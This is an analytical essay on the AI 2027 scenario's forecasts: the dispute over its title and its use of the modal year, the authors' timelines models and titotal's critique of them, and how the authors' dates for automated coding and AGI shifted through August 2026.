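Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, noticed the gap within weeks. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, under the heading "Mode ≠ Median", he wrote that as far as he could tell, nobody associated with the scenario was "actually expecting things to go as fast as depicted". He predicted that people would look back on it as too fast, and wished the authors had warned of this more visibly. Lifland replied that perhaps they should have, but that more caveats might have made them less credible to readers outside their circle, who treat caveats differently. He also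 thought a caveat in the first footnote was already fairly prominent.

### The dispute over the title

The story stayed in 2027 because of the work needed to rewrite it. Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029, or changing the speed of the takeoff, would have been a very large job, and Kokotajlo thought the extra year made no real difference to the implications. But neither point explains the title, since the team could have left the year out of it without rewriting any scenes.

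The AI 2027 team chose the title with an internal survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", which had held up well but which he had never finished. His second was "Crunchtime 2027" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Earlier discussions had persuaded him that the title should be short and contain the year. Looking back, he thinks only his third choice would have been better than *AI 2027*, and even that option came with a web address that included 2027.

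In November 2025, several people, including Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, publicly argued that the scenario's title obscured the uncertainty. Kokotajlo replied that month that events did seem to be moving "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, but that the authors' timelines had already been longer than 2027 when they published it.

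On November 22 the authors kept the title but added a note to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year at the time of publication", and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". They linked those words to an explanation of right-skewed distributions and gave the range of 2028 to 2035 in another footnote.

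The note corrects the main misunderstanding but slightly oversimplifies. A median of 2035 is eight years later than 2027, which is more than "somewhat longer". "Our modal year" also implies that all five authors had the same one, but Lifland has said that most of their modes were around 2027 or 2028, and that he meant the most likely year for a superhuman coder, a lower bar than AGI.

Kokotajlo had good evidence that the authors hadn't changed their story after the fact, since the original footnote and Alexander's launch post both predate the dispute. But his critics reasonably objected to the title, because people repeat titles without footnotes. The AI Futures Project conceded part of this in January 2026, when it wrote that "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently".

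Lifland also thinks the name helped focus attention on the date, more than the team had anticipated. He still considers the effect good on balance, because many readers came to believe that AGI could arrive soon, which was roughly what the authors wanted to tell them. But he was disappointed by how little work built on the scenario. The authors offered prizes for rival scenarios, but the submissions weren't as exciting as they had hoped.

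### Is it misleading to choose the most likely year?

Some critics think the authors should have set the story later, whatever they called it. In an online debate among effective altruists, a community that has long funded work on AI risk, one participant said that choosing the most likely year felt "a bit disingenuous". Since Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, he would have expected a story set in 2029 or 2030. He also worried that if 2027 passed without AGI, people would conclude that the authors are always wrong and miss the point of the warning.

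One of the scenario's authors answered that using the mode is fair if the date lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the forecaster is open about the choice. 2027 easily meets the first condition for Kokotajlo, whose estimate of 40 percent puts the end of that year at his 40th percentile. It also meets it on Alexander's estimate of about one in five. It may not for whoever had the median of 2035, since the only public figure that covers every author is a minimum of 10 percent, which is below the 15th percentile. Whether the team met the second condition depends on whether disclosure in a footnote counts as being open.

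Another participant defended the early date with an analogy. Someone who expects a project to take six months might list steps that add up to only four, because the other two months are an allowance for delays they can't name in advance. A scenario is like that list of steps. To set the story in 2031, the authors would have had to invent particular setbacks, each of them unlikely, and readers would have learned less about how the authors thought AI development worked.

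I think this is the best argument for a fast story, but it also shows why nobody should use such a story as a forecast.

Harms made the same point by comparing the team's method to planning a building or software project. People who estimate such a project by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step usually finish late, a pattern psychologists call the planning fallacy.

A chain of most likely steps doesn't necessarily add up to the most likely outcome. Suppose a project has five steps, each with a 60 percent chance of taking three months, a 30 percent chance of taking six and a 10 percent chance of taking twelve. Three months is the most likely time for every step, so a plan built from those times takes 15 months. But the chance that all five steps go that fast is only about 8 percent. The most likely total is a tie between 18 and 21 months, and the average is 24 months.

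This objection applies to the scenario's details more than to its date. The authors started from Kokotajlo's median and fitted the steps to it, rather than adding up steps to get 2027. Lifland was also aware of a related problem, that a story made only of likely events has too few surprises. A wild event with a 3 percent chance each month is never the most likely thing to happen next, yet over two years it has about a 52 percent chance of happening at least once. The authors included some unlikely developments for this reason, and Lifland now suspects they should have included more.

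Setting a scenario in the forecaster's most likely year, the mode, favors earlier dates. AGI forecasts have long right tails, so the mode nearly always comes before the median, the year by which the forecaster gives AGI an even chance of arriving. A forecaster who always writes about the mode will therefore nearly always give the public a date earlier than their median. The mode can also be unlikely itself, since in a forecast spread over several decades even the most likely year may have only a 10 percent chance.

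The authors reply that people prepare for floods and wars they think will probably not happen, and that a 40 percent chance of AGI within three years, if Kokotajlo was right, would be more than enough reason to prepare. One co-author said he gave some weight to telling people how soon things could get crazy, though he wasn't sure whether this had been decisive. Kokotajlo, asked whether he had honestly thought the timeline was that short, said yes. On this view, a story set in 2027 was a legitimate warning. But such a warning should state the probability, and the foreword included neither the 40 percent figure nor the authors' medians.

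### Why *AI 2040* isn't a new forecast

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another scenario with a year in its title, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) also presented the plan as a call to slow everything down.

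In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes how the delay would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. The authors estimate that the countries could find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. They move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect. The countries gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant people. They then use those systems to work out how to make more powerful AI safe, and around 2040 they trust AI with some of the highest powers of government.

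The length of the delay comes from estimates of how long such a deal could last. Alexander's precedents are START and New START, the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which together lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A country that secretly kept the missing 1.5 percent of chips might need somewhat more than a decade to build a dangerous AI with them. As chips and algorithms improve, training such an AI eventually takes so little hardware that inspectors can't find it. These limits give the governments a reason to finish within a couple of decades, but they are not estimates of when companies could build superintelligence if nobody stopped them. Alexander doesn't treat 2040 as a firm date even within the plan. He writes that superintelligence follows soon after the handover only "for narrative flow", and that if the AIs say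 they need until 2100 to be sure it is safe, people should give them that long.

Kokotajlo has had to defend the proposal against people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, arguing that people have to avoid the risks of AI if they want to benefit from the growth. In an interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, he repeated that Plan A is not a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Without a deliberate slowdown, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 in the first scenario and in 2030 in the second. Those are the dates to compare, though someone who saw only the two titles might think the group had pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

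## Did the modelling published with AI 2027 support the date?

The modelling supported 2027 as a plausible year for a superhuman coder, the AI programmer that arrives in March 2027 in the story, but not as the expected year for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the simpler of the two models originally gave about a 55 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Correcting mistakes that readers had found lowered that to about 30 percent.

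Lifland and Jurkovic built both models, and professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch supplied their own inputs for the more complex one. Each model is a simulation that picks a value for every uncertain input, calculates when the superhuman coder would arrive, and repeats this thousands of times with different values. The median is the date by which half of the runs have produced a superhuman coder.

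### Extending METR's trend

The simpler model, "time-horizon extension", starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. An AI has an 80 percent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80 percent of hour-long tasks. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It found a faster rate since the start of 2024, about every three and a half months, but few data points supported it.

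The *Timelines Forecast* supplement to AI 2027 extends this trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. These are the main inputs:

- Starting horizon: 15 minutes, the 80 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- Required horizon: 10 years of human work for Lifland, and a month and a half for Jurkovic.
- First doubling: 4.5 months, with an 80 percent range of 2.5 to 9.
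- Later doublings: Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45 percent to superexponential growth, in which each takes 10 percent less time than the last. He gave the other 10 percent to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50, 40 and 10.

The model then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI systems in-house than they have released. It also shortens the estimated time to allow for AI's growing help with AI research.

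Lifland thought an AI able to finish six-month projects reliably would be good enough in a real company. He raised the requirement to ten years because METR's tasks give an AI better feedback than real projects do, and because METR timed people who didn't already know the code. He was very unsure of this figure and gave a range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic set a lower requirement, partly because METR's human testers had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes.

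The middle value of each input gives these waiting times, before any of the adjustments:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | about 16 | about 10 |
| Wait if growth is exponential | 73 months | 45 months |
| Wait if growth is superexponential | 37 months | 29 months |

Lifland's two waits, counted from April 2025, end in spring 2031 and spring 2028, but the model's median with his inputs was August 2027. So even with superexponential growth, his 2027 result depended on AI substantially speeding up AI research before the superhuman coder arrived.

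### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the other model, "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when AI will score 1.5 on METR's RE-Bench test, roughly what the team thought the best human could average with eight hours per task. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

An AI that reached this score still couldn't do an engineer's job. RE-Bench tasks involve little code, and the AI can check its score as it works. The forecasters therefore estimated how much further progress each missing ability would take, in months at the 2024 pace. Their medians were:

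| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier AI | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. The calendar time is shorter because progress in the simulation speeds up as the gaps close. In Lifland's median estimate, AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5 by the time the superhuman coder arrives. In Jurkovic's, the multiplier is 5.5. The resulting median arrival dates were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

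Much of the disagreement comes from the gaps with the least data. The team acknowledges in the supplement that it had better data on time horizons and on cost and speed than on the rest. To estimate the gap for work without feedback, Lifland multiplied several guessed ranges, used OpenAI's o3-mini for the arithmetic, and got 0.8 to 45 months. "This seems roughly right so I'll go with that," he wrote. FutureSearch's forecasters thought AI might struggle more without feedback, and their median for this gap was three times his.

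### Why Lifland's own median was 2030

Lifland's own median was 2030, later than either model's. He explained in the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts that he had allowed for the framework being poor or missing something important. He also gave some weight to other models and rules of thumb, which mostly suggested later dates. Both models excluded the possibility that a war, pandemic, government slowdown or major supply problem would interrupt progress.

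The other forecasters made smaller adjustments in the same direction, Jurkovic from 2027 to 2028 and FutureSearch from 2032 to 2033. None of them treated the simulations' output as a final forecast, and the supplement listed all three adjusted dates beside the models' results.

### Why the superexponential curve runs out after 45 months

Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. The first n doublings then take:

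T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10T, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in about January 2029, even without any help from AI research.

| Doublings | Months elapsed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
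| 10 | 29 | about a month and a half of work |
| 20 | 40 | about 130 years of work |
| 30 | 43 | about 134,000 years of work |

The starting horizon has no effect on the 45 months. If it were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, AI would need about 36 extra doublings to reach Lifland's ten years. Those doublings would add more than 13 years under exponential growth, but only eight months on the superexponential curve, because the later doublings take very little time.

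The end date depends on the length of the first doubling and on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. With 10 percent shortening, Lifland's range of 2.5 to 9 months for the first doubling puts the limit 25 to 90 months away. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the limit would be 90 months away if each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, and 30 months away at 15 percent. The April 2025 model used exactly 10 percent in every superexponential run, so its results understated the uncertainty.

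In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique centred on this curve. Titotal argued that many curves grow faster than an exponential and that the team hadn't justified choosing this one. As a demonstration, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data about equally well. One, of the same type as the model's, reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months. Another reader had already become suspicious of the curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that praised the critique, describes how that reader had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code.

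In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replied to the nanosecond example by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on what AI can already do. By that rule, an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling, and the limit would be more than 160 years away. This answers the example well, but it doesn't explain why the first doubling from 15 minutes should take 4.5 months or why each later doubling should take 10 percent less time than the one before.

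The timelines forecast gave two arguments for the superexponential shape itself. First, an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, a point METR had also made. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. Second, very long projects depend mostly on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long project to another. Going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than going from one minute to two.

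Neither argument shows that the acceleration had begun by 2025, when the horizon was 15 minutes. Lifland expected it to become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months. To test his intuitions, he estimated how hard different doublings would be, then worked out what his answers implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling was about 7 percent easier than the last at horizons between hours and weeks, and about 30 percent easier between weeks and years. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones, but found no equally simple curve that fitted better.

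Titotal also objected to the far end of the curve, where the horizon grows from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. This leaves little time to gather new data or train a new model, and the simulation accounts for AI's help with research separately, so it's unclear what would cause the improvement. The authors' argument about general skills gives a reason for doublings to get easier, but it doesn't show that they could get this easy. Titotal and the authors never settled the point. By December the authors thought they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45 percent chance.

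### The mistakes that titotal found

Titotal's most important finding was that when the model is run backward, its multiplier for AI's help with research falls below 1 in years before 2025, which would mean AI was slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent.

The cause was a programming error. Lifland wanted the speedup, meaning the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow by a constant percentage, but the code applied that growth to the whole multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the value halfway through should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. At these settings, progress that would take 40 months at the 2024 pace would take about 26 months under the intended method and about 21 under the code. The AI Futures Project calculated that fixing the error delayed the time-horizon model's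 median by nine months.

The fix also made the superexponential runs match METR's past data much better, and the exponential runs match the earliest data worse. The authors attributed the improvement largely to luck, because they hadn't checked the match before publication. They thought neither result should count for much, since a single noisy set of measurements can't show which shape the future trend will take.

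Titotal raised several other problems:

- The S-shaped curve for RE-Bench never entered the simulation. The forecasters used their own date ranges instead, which for Lifland ran from September 2025 to the start of 2031. The authors pointed out that the supplement included these ranges, but agreed that the text was unclear and that the RE-Bench step had little purpose. They left it out of their next model.
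- The team chose the curve's upper limit by judgment. When titotal let a program choose it, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. The authors had the better argument here, because some people had already scored about twice as high.
- The supposedly exponential runs grew faster than exponentially once AI began to help with research. The authors added a clarification.
- In a footnote, the supplement argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training, and that this made superexponential growth more likely. Titotal showed that it pointed towards slower growth if anything, and the authors withdrew the argument.

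A separate dispute concerned a graph in the scenario that showed time horizons rising steeply towards a superhuman coder in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Alexander later shared versions of it with new results added, as weak evidence that the forecast was on track. But the curve was a simplified version that Lifland had drawn, not the output of either model. Each doubling was meant to be 15 percent easier, rather than 10, and the authors later found a bug in that version too. They apologised, but noted that the real model predicted slower growth during 2025 than the graph did, so the new results would have looked even better against it.

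A single result could not have settled much. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 26 minutes. That implies a doubling time of about seven months if measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, which matches the long-run trend, but about four months if measured from the publication of the AI 2027 model in April, which matches the faster trend.

### How much of the case for 2027 survived

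Titotal's correction accounts for about a third of the total change in the time-horizon model's median. Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The largest revision took better account of diminishing returns, meaning that each further advance tends to require more research than the last. The May revisions moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. Fixing the bug titotal found then moved the time-horizon median to November 2029.

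The most likely year changed much less. In the time-horizon model it moved from 2026 to 2027 with the May revisions, and in the benchmarks-and-gaps model it went from 2027 to a near tie between 2027 and 2028. Those figures predate the bug fix.

The corrections lowered the odds considerably, but a 30 percent chance is still a serious possibility, as the AI Futures Project argued. It supports the story much less than a 55 percent chance would, and it still depends on the disputed curve. Lifland wrote in June 2025 that someone who was very confident that growth wasn't inherently superexponential should give a much lower chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, though still more than 10 percent if they accepted his other inputs. All these figures are for a superhuman coder, not AGI.

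Titotal's broader objection was that METR's eleven data points couldn't support a model with so many adjustable inputs. Titotal drew six curves, all defensible fits to the data, that put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The AI 2027 team agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog.

They disagreed about how people should act on such uncertain evidence. Titotal thought nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theory or testing behind it, and recommended plans that would work in many futures. Lifland answered that people can't avoid assumptions about AGI. Someone deciding whether to start law school, for example, has to pay now for benefits spread over a career, so ignoring AGI amounts to assuming it is far away. He thought a flawed model combined with judgment was better than judgment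 alone.

That is a reasonable defence of building the model, but a weaker one of using it as evidence for 2027. The team chose many of its most important inputs by intuition, so its output partly repeats what they already believed. The model still showed which beliefs the date depended on, and it let outsiders find errors that would have stayed hidden in an intuitive forecast. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections, and in December the team replaced both models with a new one.

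Actual progress has since supported the scenario's timeline somewhat more than the corrected medians did. In 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that progress was about 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario had predicted. If that pace continued, the superhuman coder that the scenario predicted for March 2027 would arrive between about June and the end of that year.

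## Why did the authors move their dates later, and then earlier, up to August 2026?

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 mainly because they decided their first model had overstated how much AI would speed up AI research. They moved them earlier in 2026 mainly because coding agents improved faster than they expected. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding was November 2027, a little earlier than the date he gave for a similar milestone when *AI 2027* came out.

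The first table covers TED-AI, the milestone that the authors treat as AGI. A dash means that the forecaster gave no new figure.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI | Lifland's median for TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

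The April 2026 figures are approximate, since they apply the authors' statement that both medians moved about a year and a half sooner.

The second table covers the Automated Coder (AC), except for the April 2025 row, which covers the superhuman coder. The superhuman coder has to meet a stricter test of cost and speed.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
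| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

### The moves of 2025

Lifland was the first to change his forecast, in July. Besides the corrections to the April model, the AI Futures Project lists "downlift" as a reason. The word refers to a randomised trial in which METR gave open-source developers real tasks and allowed AI tools on only some of them. The developers took longer on the tasks where they could use AI. This cast doubt on the April model's assumption that AI was already speeding up its own development.

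Kokotajlo moved from 2028 to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. At the start of the year, Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. He explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that with such progress, AI might by then have had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person eight hours. Progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. He concluded that the full automation of AI research within three years was about half as likely as he had believed. Kokotajlo agreed with the direction of this change, though his numbers differed.

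In November, Kokotajlo changed his date to 2030 because events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland changed his to 2035 because of early results from a new model the team was building. The January 2026 figures were mostly the same years with a month added.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The team published the new model at the end of December 2025. The April 2025 work had used separate models to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive and what would follow. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the new model covers the whole path to superintelligence with one set of formulas. Like its predecessors, it runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

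The simulation first estimates when AI will automate coding. It extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder, but makes the trend depend on effective compute, not just on time. Progress can therefore slow if companies run short of chips, money, energy or researchers. It can also speed up as AI helps with research, or if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before.

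After that, the limit is research taste, the skill of choosing a research direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AI that codes perfectly but picks poor experiments will waste a company's computing power. The model estimates how long AI takes to get from automated coding to the taste of the best human researcher. An AI that reaches that point counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

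From there the AI improves itself. Whether this becomes an explosion depends on whether the AI's ability to find good ideas grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. With Lifland's median inputs, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of simulations, the doublings get shorter. In the April 2025 model, each doubling took roughly 30 percent less time than the one before.

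The model also gives dates for TED-AI, but the authors call the model's conversion from research skill to general ability "very rough". They define TED-AI there as a system that could automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation, with the resources of a large technology company. The coding dates are based on more data than the AGI dates.

### Why the new model gave later dates

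With median inputs and superexponential growth, the original time-horizon model reached the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model, with Lifland's inputs, reached it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five years as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
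| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The two years come from two flaws in the old model. It didn't properly allow for diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, algorithms permanently improved twice as fast. It also overestimated how much AI systems only partway to a superhuman coder would speed up research. About half of that overestimate came from the programming error that titotal had exposed, and the rest from an optimistic choice of method. Since the team had already corrected both the error and the treatment of diminishing returns in the old model, the five years include those earlier delays.

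The last row corrects an omission. The April model treated research labour as the only input to better algorithms, so large numbers of automated coders could speed up algorithmic progress a great deal. In practice, researchers have to test ideas by training models, which takes computing power that extra coders don't provide.

Only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old inputs had implied. The team said that improving the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. The later dates are therefore weak evidence that AI was slowing down, although some newspapers presented them as a sign of a slowdown.

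They are stronger evidence that the dates depend on how the team builds its models. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth and kept his other inputs, his date for AC moved five years later, to 2034. When he then used the faster doubling time of about four months that METR had measured since 2024, the date moved earlier, to 2030. He wasn't sure that he should keep the other inputs fixed, because the horizon that AC requires also depends on which kind of growth one assumes.

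### What the authors changed by judgment

Both men adjusted the model's results. In December Lifland moved his AC median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, because he expected the model to contain mistakes that nobody had found and thought a shortage of good training data might slow progress. He had made the same kind of allowance in April 2025 and was glad that he had. His forecast gave a 10 percent chance of AC by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would take until after 2085.

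For TED-AI he adjusted in the other direction, and by January his median was a year and a half earlier than the model's. The model doesn't account for AI speeding up chip design and production or automating the wider economy, and he thought either could shorten the takeoff.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median but gave more probability to both very early and very late dates. He put the chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 at 9 percent and the chance of no AGI even in 2050 at 6 percent. He felt that AC was no more than five years away and that events would follow the scenario only a year or two late, but he trusted the model over his instincts.

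He also wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates, and that he expected to move his forecast earlier when he revisited the question in one to three months. In principle, a forecaster who expects to move in a known direction should do so immediately, so his published median was probably a little later than what he believed.

He said in advance what would change his forecast. He would move it earlier if benchmark trends continued at their current pace, or if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026. He would move it later if revenue grew twofold or less. He thought the benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow within a year or two. In his view, much of the recent speedup came from companies expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and they couldn't keep expanding it at that rate once it made up most of their training.

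### Grading the scenario's first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo tried a method that didn't require a model of AI research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and calculated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. A pace of 100 percent would mean that events were on schedule, and 50 percent that they were taking twice as long.

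The results varied a lot:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027. Against the faulty curve that the authors had shared in a graph, the pace was only 66 percent.
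- OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, though the authors doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's.
- AI's contribution to research speed was well behind. The authors had lowered their estimate of what it had been in early 2025, so their figure for the end of the year was close to what they had originally assumed at the start.

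Averaging these gave an overall pace of about 65 percent. Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Treating all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, making their own scenario look more accurate. They had a fair reason for averaging by category, since they were much less sure what AI could do with a given amount of computing power than how much of it companies would have.

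Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up better than its numbers. As it predicted, companies advertised agents that could book trips or order food, few people used them, and coding agents became useful at work. But the scenario has OpenBrain leading its rivals by three to nine months, while the authors put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months.

The scenario runs for 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. Dividing that length by the pace of real progress gives the number of months the same events would take. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, they would take about 51 months, which puts superintelligence in mid-2029. In July 2026 the authors added a note saying that newer data suggested a pace of about 75 percent, which shortens the period to 44 months and puts superintelligence around the end of 2028. The same calculation works for the automation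 of coding, which the authors place 21 months into the scenario, at the start of 2027.

| Pace | Automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (the scenario) | 21 months: start of 2027 | 33 months: end of 2027 |
| 75 percent | 28 months: summer of 2027 | 44 months: end of 2028 |
| 65 percent | 32 months: end of 2027 | 51 months: mid-2029 |

The projected date of superintelligence also depends on which average is used. It would be the end of 2029 with the lowest figure, 58 percent, and the summer of 2028 with the highest, 84 percent.

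Lifland and Kokotajlo used the AI Futures Model to adjust these dates because they expected training computation and research staff to grow more slowly in future. The takeoff at 65 percent, which had run from late 2027 through mid-2029, now ran from mid-2028 through mid-2030. The adjusted takeoff began earlier than either man expected at the time. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, but he thought the rest of the takeoff would take only about a year. Lifland's median was in the early 2030s, with a takeoff of about two years.

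An obvious weakness of the method is that it stretches the whole story evenly, although most of the acceleration comes in 2027. A year of ordinary growth in revenue and data centres is a poor test of that later acceleration. The most relevant measure, AI's contribution to research speed, was among those furthest behind. The authors acknowledged a similar problem when they guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

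### Why the dates moved earlier in April 2026

On April 2 Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the changes to faster progress in agentic coding than they had expected over the previous three to five months.

Most of the evidence came from METR. The new version of its time-horizon measurements showed a faster trend than the old version, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. The authors had been using a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo shortened to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

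Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change is more subjective than the new doubling time, since no measurement shows what horizon is enough to replace a company's engineers.

It also explains much of his disagreement with Lifland, who thought AC would need a horizon of 125 years. In a reply to a reader, Lifland calculated the effect of each difference. With Kokotajlo's median inputs, the model's date for AC was June 2028. Changing the doubling time to Lifland's moved this to October 2028, and changing the required horizon as well moved it to December 2029, almost exactly Lifland's result. Going from one year to 125 takes about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at 4.5 months each. In the model they take only 14 months, under the assumptions that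 the doublings get easier and that AI speeds up the research.

Revenue also met the test that Kokotajlo had set in December. Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year. Revenue from its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. The authors also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research sooner than the authors did. They thought that if nobody inside the companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

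Unlike the long delay from the new forecasting model, this move came mostly from developments in AI, but it rested on only a few months of data. Kokotajlo had expected the fast trend to weaken within a year or two, and one more quarter on that trend couldn't rule out such a slowdown.

### What coding uplift and revenue added in August 2026

By the summer the authors were unhappy with relying on time horizons. Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did, and people who disagreed about superexponential growth got very different dates from the same data. On August 16, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive.

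Their preferred measure was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect and 2 means that they work twice as fast. In the simplest version, the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

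log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The end point is easier to judge here than with time horizons. Experts could plausibly disagree about whether AC means an uplift of 20 or 32 (the full model's median), but at this pace the choice changes the date by less than four months. With time horizons, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's end points differed by a factor of 125.

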